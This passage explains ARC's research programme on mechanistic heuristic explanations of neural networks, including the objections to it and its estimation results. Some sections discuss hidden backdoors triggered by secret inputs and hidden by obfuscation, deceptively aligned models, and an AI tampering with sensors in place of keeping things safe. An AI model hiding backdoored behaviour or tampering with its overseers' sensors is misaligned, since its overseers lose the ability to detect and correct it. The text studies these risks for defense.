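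Mathematicians can explain why many Hadamard matrices exist. For example, arranging four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square and reversing every sign in one of them gives a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. But none of the known constructions covers every multiple of 4, and ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument that does and couldn't find one. A researcher who has since left ARC concluded that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed, and called this an awkward belief to base AI safety work on.

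The case isn't a counterexample, since someone may still find a reason. But it casts some doubt on the claim that reasons are short, which ARC needs because an algorithm has to find them. The same researcher also doubted that some proven results have short explanations. One is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. This has several known proofs, but it isn't clear that any explanation of it is about as simple as the statement. Nobody can settle such doubts without a formal language for measuring the length of an explanation.

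### True statements that nobody can prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list the axioms, then some true statements can't be proved from them. If a reason had to be a proof, this would be a serious problem for the no-coincidence principle.

ARC replies that a heuristic argument also counts as a reason. The mathematician John Conway used the word "probvious" for statements that have a convincing argument but perhaps no proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias. Up to a given number, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave 1 (below 100, there are 13 that leave 3 and 11 that leave 1). Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but when Neyman wrote in 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann Hypothesis.

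If a particular circuit has P, we could in principle prove it by running the circuit on all 2²ⁿ inputs, but there may be no short proof. For example, a circuit might read its first n bits as a piece of mathematical reasoning and flip its last n bits unless that reasoning derives a contradiction from some powerful set of axioms. This circuit has P if no derivation of a contradiction fits in n bits. There may be no short proof of that, but V doesn't need one. Given advice that the circuit contains a program for checking mathematical reasoning, which random circuits don't, V can accept the circuit without determining whether the axioms are consistent.

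One commenter on Neyman's post objected that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have its own blind spots, and that most true statements are true for no further reason. If we pick an arbitrary simple program and it is still running after thousands of steps, there may be no further explanation for why it hasn't stopped.

ARC's researchers agree that many facts have no explanation, but say these facts aren't surprising enough to need one. Suppose there are 1,024 cases, so picking one out takes 10 bits, and each has a 1% chance of having some odd property. About ten will have it by luck, and nobody should look for a reason in each. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be explained by the number of cases we could have picked, as with P. This gives ARC a criterion to use in place of mathematicians' taste, but it doesn't prove the commenter wrong, because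 some facts far more surprising than these could still be true for no reason.

### Whether logic and statistics belong together

A former ARC intern raised a different objection in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. He writes that he left after about three months without believing in the basic idea. ARC wanted a single language for both proofs and statistical estimates, and he saw no reason to think one existed. Assuming independence often works well in both number theory and statistical models of the world, but to him this showed only that simple models are often useful. He thought ARC's favourite examples, such as twin primes, just happened to involve both logic and statistics.

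He changed his mind after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained some of the ideas to him in a new way. If we accept even a vague version of the no-coincidence principle, it makes sense to ask for all the reasons a circuit might behave surprisingly, and a complete list would have to include both kinds of reason.

Suppose one output bit of a circuit is always zero. The reason might be statistical. If the bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight possible cases, and a random rule gives zero in all eight with probability 1/256, so luck is a reasonable explanation. Or the reason might be logical. The bit might become 1 only if the circuit finds a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis, in which case explaining why it is always zero requires knowing that the hypothesis is true. A large circuit could combine many parts of both kinds, and explaining it would then require both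 statistics and logic.

The intern still expects any very ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable, because of incompleteness and because cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour. He had also sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to logic is the same as adding axioms. He no longer thinks this makes the project pointless, since mathematicians have developed useful methods for whole-number equations even though such equations can encode any logical statement. But he considers twin primes a misleading way to introduce the idea, and thinks ARC's results so far aren't exciting enough to show that the field is productive. He would rather see ARC study particular systems in detail than pursue universal claims.

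### What a counterexample would look like

A single strange circuit couldn't refute the computational conjecture, because the verifier V could contain a finite list of exceptions. To refute it, someone would have to show that every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also rejects some circuits that have P, whatever polynomial limits we set on the advice length and running time.

It would be hard to give explicit examples of those circuits. Suppose someone described an infinite family of them and proved that they all had P. One commenter noticed that this proof has a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family, and a verifier could accept them all. ARC's researchers reply that this argument rules out only explicit examples. Someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to say which.

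Less conclusive evidence could come from a single case. A computer could run a circuit with n = 20 on all 1.1 trillion inputs that end in 20 zeros. If none of the outputs ended in 20 zeros, and the circuit otherwise looked random to everyone who studied it, ARC would have to say that there was a reason nobody had found yet. One such circuit might not worry ARC much, but if people kept finding them and still couldn't explain them after years of work, that would be hard to reconcile with the principle.

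For neural networks, the equivalent would be a small network that does far better than a heuristic estimate predicts, without anyone being able to explain why. An ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 overview that continued failure to understand even simple examples of structure would be "a huge red flag". Neyman writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks can be explained in its sense and change research direction.

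## Can the explanation be found at an affordable cost?

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, ARC's plan won't work unless someone can find it at a price AI companies would pay. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just come back to run the organisation, wrote that everything a computer does very likely has a good explanation. But he gave "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it.

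If the computation needed to find an explanation grew even slightly faster than the computation needed for training, the gap could become very large for large models. For example, if the number of operations needed to find an explanation grew as the number needed for training raised to the power 1.2, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take more than 10³¹ to explain, over 100,000 times as many. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

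### Searching for explanations during training

Christiano gave his reasons for optimism in a 2022 post for ARC. Training searches for weights that give a low loss. With a formal definition of an explanation, finding one would also be a search, for numbers that give a good score. A simple hope is that an explanation needs no more numbers than the model does, so that the two searches can run side by side and use similar amounts of compute.

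The argument is easiest to follow for blind guessing. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a model. Trying every possibility will find the best one within about a million attempts. If 20 bits are also enough for its explanation, finding that takes at most another million. As long as scoring an explanation takes no more computation than testing a model, finding the explanation as well at most doubles the total computation.

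A less wasteful method is local search, which makes small random changes to a model and keeps those that lower the loss. The model keeps changing, and finding a new explanation from scratch each time would take far too much computation. A small final explanation is therefore not enough, and Christiano needs the argument to hold at every step. Given a good explanation of the current model, a small change to the model should require an equally small change to the explanation. If the search tries a thousand random changes before one improves the model, repairing the explanation should take only about a thousand tries.

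Real networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust all the weights at once instead of guessing. Christiano found this more complicated to analyse than local search. He thought it very plausible that an argument that worked for local search would extend to gradient descent, but he didn't give one.

### Gliders in the game of life

Christiano also pointed out that explanations can be larger than models. His counterexample comes from the game of life, which is played on an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, as long as it meets nothing.

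ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes a hypothetical in which scientists can see only two cells of the game's grid, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B would be alive exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. The scientists train a model that reproduces their observations. Unknown to them, the model does this by filling a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and then applying the rules of the game a thousand times.

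The simplest heuristic estimate treats all the cells as independent. It predicts that the share of live cells will fall from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two, and it implies no connection between A and B. We can improve it by accounting for gliders. The chance that one starts at any given cell is about 0.004%, and a glider on the right diagonal will pass through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This raises the estimate for the A–B pattern fortyfold, to about 0.004%. That is still less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

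The rules of the game take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some other correlation might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, and such patterns can be arbitrarily large. A search that stopped once training had found the rules might never find the pattern.

Christiano fixes this by counting the compute needed to run the model as well as the compute needed to find it. A pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often. Gliders start at roughly one cell in 25,000, so a program that examined random patches of the grid would soon come across one. If it examined as many cells as the model simulates, it would find gliders as quickly as they emerge in the model. The search would then take no more compute than running the model.

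The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. Training puts some structure into the weights, and the search should pick this up during training. Other structure, such as gliders, arises by chance when the model runs, and the search should find it about as often as it appears in the model's runs. The search would still need a scoring method to recognise which of the many patterns it finds are worth recording, and ARC didn't have one. In 2022 Christiano had neither a proof of the conjecture nor a clear counterexample.

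### Telling good actions from bad

Christiano suggested that if explanations are too hard to find, people may have a deeper problem that would also defeat other approaches to AI safety. A system that searches for actions with good predicted results has to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors. He expects tampering to become the more common of the two as safety becomes harder to achieve.

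Researchers usually assume that some efficient test could tell these actions apart, and that the difficulty is getting a model to apply it honestly. If no such test exists, even perfect labels for every training example wouldn't help, because no network of a practical size could learn the distinction. Christiano writes that in that case the model, in a deep sense, doesn't even "know" that it is tampering.

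ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* develops this worry, and prime numbers offer a comparison. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Few other numbers pass this test, but 561 does, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. So a number can pass for two different reasons, and the test doesn't show which.

A better test checks the intermediate steps. When we divide by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could give a remainder of 1 when squared, so the 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Mathematicians had to invent this test, and Christiano wanted to know whether a program could get from the weaker test to a reliable one mechanically. If there were no efficient test for primes, no choice of loss could train a network to recognise them.

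The fallback doesn't make explanations easier to find. There might also be an efficient test for tampering even if a full explanation of the model is too hard to find. ARC's plan would then fail, while a simpler one might succeed. Christiano thought this less likely than not, because he expected the reasons a test exists to suggest that explanations can be found too.

### Programs that hide how they work

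Cryptography gives a more specific reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program's code without changing what the program does, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with a practical amount of computing power can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. In his 2026 overview of ARC's research, Michael Winer describes this more broadly, saying that the scrambled code reveals nothing useful beyond the program's inputs and outputs. He writes that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

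Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a secret 256-bit code. Random testing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find it. An engineer might still find the part of the program that checks for the code, but obfuscation could hide that too.

An earlier paper from ARC, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studies this kind of hidden behaviour as a game. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a different output on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost the same outputs everywhere else. A defender sees a function and an input, but not how the attacker made the function, and must say whether the input is a trigger. The paper shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can reliably win when the function may be any program of manageable size. An efficient defence exists for some simpler kinds of function.

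ARC hopes to get around obfuscation by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Similarly, nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048, the number from the debate example, but anyone who had watched its makers multiply the factors together would know them. Winer gives the examples of a model learning that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, or that a particular position in Go calls for particular moves. Each fact would go into the explanation as the model learned it. If a harmful plan later relied on a fact that the model had learned but people didn't know, the estimator would have that fact too.

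This may also be why Christiano, when a commenter said that ARC's plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, replied that the two aren't really related. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, including factoring RSA-2048. ARC only needs to explain networks whose training it has watched, and it can spend about as much on explaining them as the developer spent on training them.

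But an explanation that depends on watching a model train has to start when training does. ARC recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, one of its former researchers, to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi noted in 2025 that training a language model begins with a long period in which it only learns to predict the next token. ARC would have to explain why those predictions are good, in enough detail to turn that explanation later into one of any particular behaviour. He found this daunting. He also imagined a company that only adapts a model it made years ago. ARC might have to ask that company to train a new one from scratch.

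### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation of why would involve an election, the economic conditions that led to it and, ultimately, the rest of history, none of which is inside the network. For an explanation of GPT-2, it is just a fact about the training data that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

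An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given, but not just any facts. Suppose a model behaves well in every test in which the prompt asks it to. If we accepted this as another fact about the data without explaining it, we would learn nothing about whether the model is deceptively aligned.

At the time, ARC planned to limit the program that searches for explanations to a percentage of the computing power used for training, rather than draw a fixed line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The program would use a score to start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain. ARC hoped the program would explain everything that could hide deception before it reached the limit.

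Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a score that rewarded such connections could lead the program to use its computing budget on rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned and doesn't use. This could take far more computation than training did, and the program might never reach the parts that matter for safety.

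We might avoid this by explaining only what the model itself knows. Matolcsi worried that this approach treats networks too much like people. ARC was then studying very small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

Another possibility was to work backwards from the outcome people want to avoid. ARC imagined having a detector that reliably recognises catastrophic actions but is too slow to check every action. It could then treat the model and the detector as one program and try to explain only why that program so rarely reports a catastrophe. Much of the information in the model would be irrelevant to that explanation. But according to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for working back from the detector to the relevant parts of the model.

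### Tools and other agents

A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running code, explaining its success rate means explaining why the software that runs the code works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation would have to cover the contents of the internet or human nature. ARC's answer was that an explanation only has to include as much information as the model has. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining how well the model actually does, rather than how well it would predict it will do.

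Explanations that appeal to someone's goals raise a similar problem. Most of us expect to find food in the shops tomorrow because competent people have the job of putting it there, and we don't need to know how they transport it. If the vault's AI system hired guards, an explanation of its plan would probably need to appeal to their goals in the same way. But we could also say that the system is competent and has the goal of making the camera show a diamond, so the camera will show one. That explanation would be equally true whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the camera. Matolcsi didn't know how ARC would decide which appeals to goals to allow.

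### The replies to Matolcsi

One reply in the comments compared finding explanations with training. Because a network has limited capacity, it must memorise some facts and derive others from more general ones. Nobody specifies which to memorise, but a reasonable division emerges as training lowers the loss. With the right score, a search for explanations might take "Obama" as given to the same extent that training did. It wouldn't take deception as given, because a deceptive model's good behaviour results from its own reasoning.

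Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever makes the model perform well. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming, even though uncovering it doesn't affect performance, and ignore everything else that doesn't affect performance. He still couldn't see what kind of score would achieve this.

A researcher at ARC replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would be valuable even without a complete plan for using it. Matolcsi objected that such a theory would also have to handle empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data.

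They had found only one possible exception, estimating how often a model causes a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't think it was especially compelling. For example, a second network could generate the inputs, but it would have learned from real data too, so its behaviour would also need explaining. The researcher still preferred to work out what a heuristic explanation is before working seriously on regularities, but accepted that ARC should do some work on both at once.

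ARC had changed its position by 2026, according to a comment by a researcher who had returned to the organisation. Previously, it had been prepared to take some logical facts as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was worrying, because it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't be taken as given too. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about outside data as given. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. If ARC can't do this, it won't be able to excuse the failure by saying that the effect is an empirical regularity.

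The researcher also thought that ARC could explain a model's computation without having to ration the effort. Its estimators now have the form

Gₘ(X | π),

where m is the amount of computing the estimator may use. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation π would contain roughly a trillion numbers, and it should help to answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. The explanation would record only the structure that training produced. The estimator would work out accidental details for itself, and a larger m would let it work out more of them. Nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserved an explanation.

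For facts about the outside world, ARC would look for the simplest set that accounts for the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the network can represent it. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should leave it out. I find this a convincing answer to Matolcsi's extreme case, but ARC hasn't tested whether it also works for facts of intermediate complexity.

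ARC would treat tools in the same way, by learning from data that, for example, a calculator gives correct answers. This raises the problem of rationing again, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn. The researcher suggested learning whatever helps to predict the model's loss, since this should include everything the model could have learned. If an AI system builds another one, however, ARC can't promise that the new system will be aligned, and can only try to give the builder good methods for aligning it.

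ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples but refuses to judge a model that way. Winer justifies this difference by arguing that training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised how often people ask for help with homework, unless someone has deliberately corrupted the data.

Keeping the two kinds of learning apart can also make estimates more accurate. Suppose x follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1, and we want the average of x². If we square T samples and average the results, the expected squared error is 6/T. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of x² from that estimate, the expected squared error is about 4/T when T is large. Winer expects similar gains in much more complicated cases, but says that ARC has spent very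 little time on them.

### Advice as compression

ARC guesses that a written explanation would be some kind of compression, partly because anything with a rare property has a shorter description than a typical object of its kind. For example, the ten-weight network in AlgZoo takes 320 bits to store. Suppose only one setting of the weights in a million performs as well. We could list those settings in order and identify the network by its position in the list. That takes about 300 bits, plus a short description of the task.

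This description would be useless in practice because a computer might have to test all 2³²⁰ settings to find the network from its position. The series of longer but faster programs that Winer suggests for AlphaZero might avoid this problem.

A good description might also let ARC reuse its existing methods. Its estimators work best on networks with random weights, and a trained network is far from typical of those, but it may be typical of some narrower family. For example, the mirrored circuit that always outputs TRUE would be very unusual among random circuits but ordinary among circuits whose lower half is a negated copy of the upper half. If the advice identified the right family, the estimator could treat the network as a random member of it.

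ARC suspects that finding a short description of a network is connected to watching its training. Such a description may be a short account of a process that would produce the network, and training is one such process. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand the connection. ARC also has no non-trivial example that it fully understands, so nobody yet knows whether finding these descriptions would be practical.

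Researchers have worked through the ten-weight network by hand, but Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet give the exhaustive explanations it wants for even the simplest networks. He said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. In 2025, Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope that it could extend to models trained on real data. As things stood, he gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of success. Christiano gives it about 10%, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

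## Can an unread explanation be shown to be accurate?

If ARC found an explanation that only an algorithm could read, people would still need a way to check whether it was accurate. Since 2025, ARC has mostly used random sampling as the benchmark. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate some property of a network, and people compare its error with the error from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing.

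Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and requires no understanding of how the network works. If a network answers correctly 90% of the time, running it on 1,000 random inputs will usually estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. An algorithm that reads the weights has more information than sampling does, so ARC reasons that if the algorithm does worse, its explanation must have left out some of the network's structure.

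The contest also lets researchers test explanations they can't read. For behaviour that isn't too rare, they can run a network billions of times, treat the result as the right answer, and see which method came closer to it using much less compute.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

An algorithm could easily match sampling by sampling too. ARC rules this out by requiring a mechanistic estimate, meaning one the algorithm deduces from the network's structure.

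Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation should return

100/2ⁿ.

For n = 20, that is about 0.0001. The estimator counts the hundred 1s it has seen and keeps its original estimate of 0 for the other 1,048,476 inputs.

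This looks perverse because most people would expect the next output to be 1 too. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator could return 1 if given it. With sampling, people can infer that there is some reason for the hundred 1s, but they don't learn what it is, so they can't tell whether it applies to every input or only to the ones they happened to test.

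ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer gives a working definition, which is that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that any object's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on a hundred inputs, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. It also can't build a complicated new object out of the weights and sample that instead.

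Winer gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check a hundred numbers and find 60 with a score of +1 and 40 with −1, for a total of 20. Sampling divides this total by 100 and gives 0.2. One mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. It divides the total by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. Winer describes the assumption that the scores are unrelated as unproved but says it would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis.

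It makes no difference whether we chose the hundred numbers at random. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to choose what to examine, as long as what it finds isn't used to estimate the parts it didn't examine.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator of this kind never has to do worse than sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let x be a random input. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of

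ε² Var[M(x)],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much the outputs vary. With ε = 0.01, for example, this means 10,000 runs.

ARC's first draft says that every network design has an estimator G, and that for any weights θ there is some advice π that makes G meet four conditions at every value of ε:

1. The advice is no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights.
2. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
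3. G's squared error is at most ε² Var[M(x)].
4. G is mechanistic.

ARC limits the length of the advice partly so that it can build the advice up during training without slowing training much. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

The draft has an obvious flaw. The advice could simply state the network's average output, and G could repeat it. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average over x in a randomly chosen context. The third condition becomes

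E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random remainders. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average. No advice of a reasonable length could list them all, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them.

G doesn't have to do well in every context. A context c could itself be a computer program that the network runs, and since the advice can't depend on c, G would have to analyse even the most confusing program without advice specific to it. ARC considers that too much to ask. As a result, the principle allows large errors in a small share of contexts, which might include the ones people care about most.

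### Why matching sampling might be possible

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC expects the difference to have a cause, and describes two kinds of cause.

Several gates may share inputs, which is why treating every gate as independent gave 47% instead of 25% for the earlier three-input circuit. With advice that identifies the shared inputs, a reader could correct the estimate without running the circuit.

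The other possibility is that only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The advice then lists the bits that matter, and G uses its computing time to go through the cases. If G has time for only 512, it counts half of the rest as 1s. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points if the outputs are effectively coin tosses. Sampling with 512 runs has a typical error of 2.2 points, partly because it may test the same case twice. With 1,024 runs, G is exactly right, while sampling still has a typical error of about 1.6 points.

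At 512 runs, the mechanistic estimate is only twice as close, which is why the principle requires no more than a match. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have far more structure than this circuit.

The conjecture is still bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if it is true, we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The estimator would have to derive this from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two networks' strategies.

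### Training and explaining together

The principle says only that good advice exists. ARC has a second version, called "train and explain", for finding it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights. The seed settles every random choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, takes no more than a fixed multiple of T's time, and satisfies

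E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

Here M has the weights T(s), and E_{c,s} averages over both contexts and seeds. Because E has the seed, it can track everything T does and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the weights. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

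### Advice that nobody verifies

Neither version requires G to check that the advice is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable for two reasons. First, a solution to the train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy, whether or not anyone can verify what E writes. Second, some true and useful advice has no short justification.

For example, suppose training generates a million random circuits like the ten-bit one and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. That circuit will output 1 in about 57.6% of the 1,024 cases, with no structure to explain it. If G can check 512 cases but has no information about the selection, it will assume an even split for the rest and estimate about 53.8%. Its error of 3.8 points is larger than the 2.2 points from sampling. E observed the selection and can report that the circuit outputs 1 unusually often by chance, but it can't prove this briefly, so G has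 to rely on E's report.

ARC could require verifiable advice if it gave G more time. In the worst case of this kind, G would need extra time in proportion to the length of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, that is at least a billion times as much computing, which ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to supply.

The second reason seems sound, but the first depends on the kind of guarantee. This one is an average over training runs, whereas people want to know about the one model they will use.

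Suppose we want to estimate how often a model gives wrong answers. Nearly every training run produces a model that is wrong 10% of the time, but one in 10,000 produces a model that is wrong half the time. An estimator that returns 10% for every model has an average squared error of 0.4²/10,000, or 0.000016. With a budget of 1,000 runs of the model, the limit is about 0.09/1,000, or 0.00009. The estimator's error is well below this limit, even though its estimate for the rare model is off by 40 percentage points. Sampling that model 1,000 times would have given an estimate close to 50%.

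Sampling gives a guarantee for each model separately, because the randomness comes from inputs drawn after the model exists. In the train-and-explain version, the randomness comes from the seed, which is fixed before anyone has to decide whether to trust the model. The limit on the average squared error means that at most one run in a hundred can have a squared error more than a hundred times that limit, but nobody can tell from the average whether a particular model came from such a run.

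A company might also train a hundred models and release the one with the best estimate, which would favour models whose estimates were too optimistic. ARC's formulation can cover this, since the choice could count as part of the training algorithm. E would then have to track all hundred runs and account for the choice.

The original version of the principle covers every possible set of weights, but it is only a claim that good advice exists. The principle alone gives someone who receives unverified advice about a model no reason to think it is the good advice. Advice could also mislead through selective arguments without containing anything false. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues avoid both problems, but their bounds are often far too low.

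In the example above, the owner of the odd model could find the error by sampling. That wouldn't work for behaviour too rare to show up in samples, which is what ARC most wants to estimate.

### Cumulant propagation through a small network

ARC's most successful mechanistic estimator so far is a form of cumulant propagation, the method from its 2022 paper. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how a set of quantities varies. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they describe departures from one. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input.

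A network with two hidden neurons can show how this works. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. In network A, a single input x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x) and the other computes ReLU(−x). The output is ReLU(d), where d is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Network B is the same except that each hidden neuron has its own independent input.

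1. Each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, from standard formulas for a bell curve with its negative half set to zero.
2. The means cancel, so d has a mean of 0. If the two neurons are unrelated, the variance of d is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
3. If d follows a bell curve with mean 0, the average of ReLU(d) is 0.399 times the square root of the variance, which gives 0.329.

In network A, though, the neurons are related, because one is always zero when the other is positive. Their covariance is −0.159, and including it raises the variance of d to 1 and the estimate to 0.399. That estimate is exactly right because d equals x, which does follow a bell curve.

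In network B the covariance is zero, so including it changes nothing. The estimate is still too high because d is zero a quarter of the time, which isn't true of any bell curve. A correction based on the fourth-order cumulant removes about a third of the error.

| Cumulants included | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Covariances as well | 0.399 | 0.329 |
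| Third and fourth order as well | 0.399 | 0.313 |
| True average output | 0.399 | 0.282 |

Network B would be easier to estimate if it were wider. Suppose d combined 100 such neurons, half with a plus sign and half with a minus. The sum would be so close to a bell curve that the fourth-order correction would change the estimate by only about 0.1%. The method therefore works best on wide networks, but the number of cumulants grows quickly with width. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 ordered pairs and 17 million ordered triples.

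### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues at ARC analysed this method for networks with random weights, as networks have before training. Each network has L hidden layers of n neurons, and its inputs follow a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of a particular network, given its weights.

For a network of width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of around ε², since each run uses about n² weights per layer. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε². This makes it faster than sampling by a factor of n when the target error is fairly small, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The algorithm is faster because it stores the higher-order cumulants in a compact form. Without that, it only matches sampling. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which don't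 include ReLU, but Wu and colleagues believe that the results extend to it.

Most of their experiments used ReLU. To find the right answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

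Competing with sampling also led to changes in the algorithm. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, but a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width. The obvious version of the method makes errors in terms where the same neuron appears more than once, and those errors don't shrink either. When Wu and colleagues removed their corrections for these errors, the overall error stopped falling with width. ARC's post about the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, credits the discovery of these details to the decision to compete with sampling.

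To test rare events, Wu and colleagues made each output 1 if a certain value inside the network exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They compared their algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of computing, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's error was still below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, around two in a million. These events are the far end of a fairly smooth distribution, so they are much easier to estimate than a failure that someone has deliberately hidden behind a secret code.

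Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a program can also train a network to improve the estimate instead of its results on examples. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method is reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. If the approach worked for larger models, a developer could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in the training examples.

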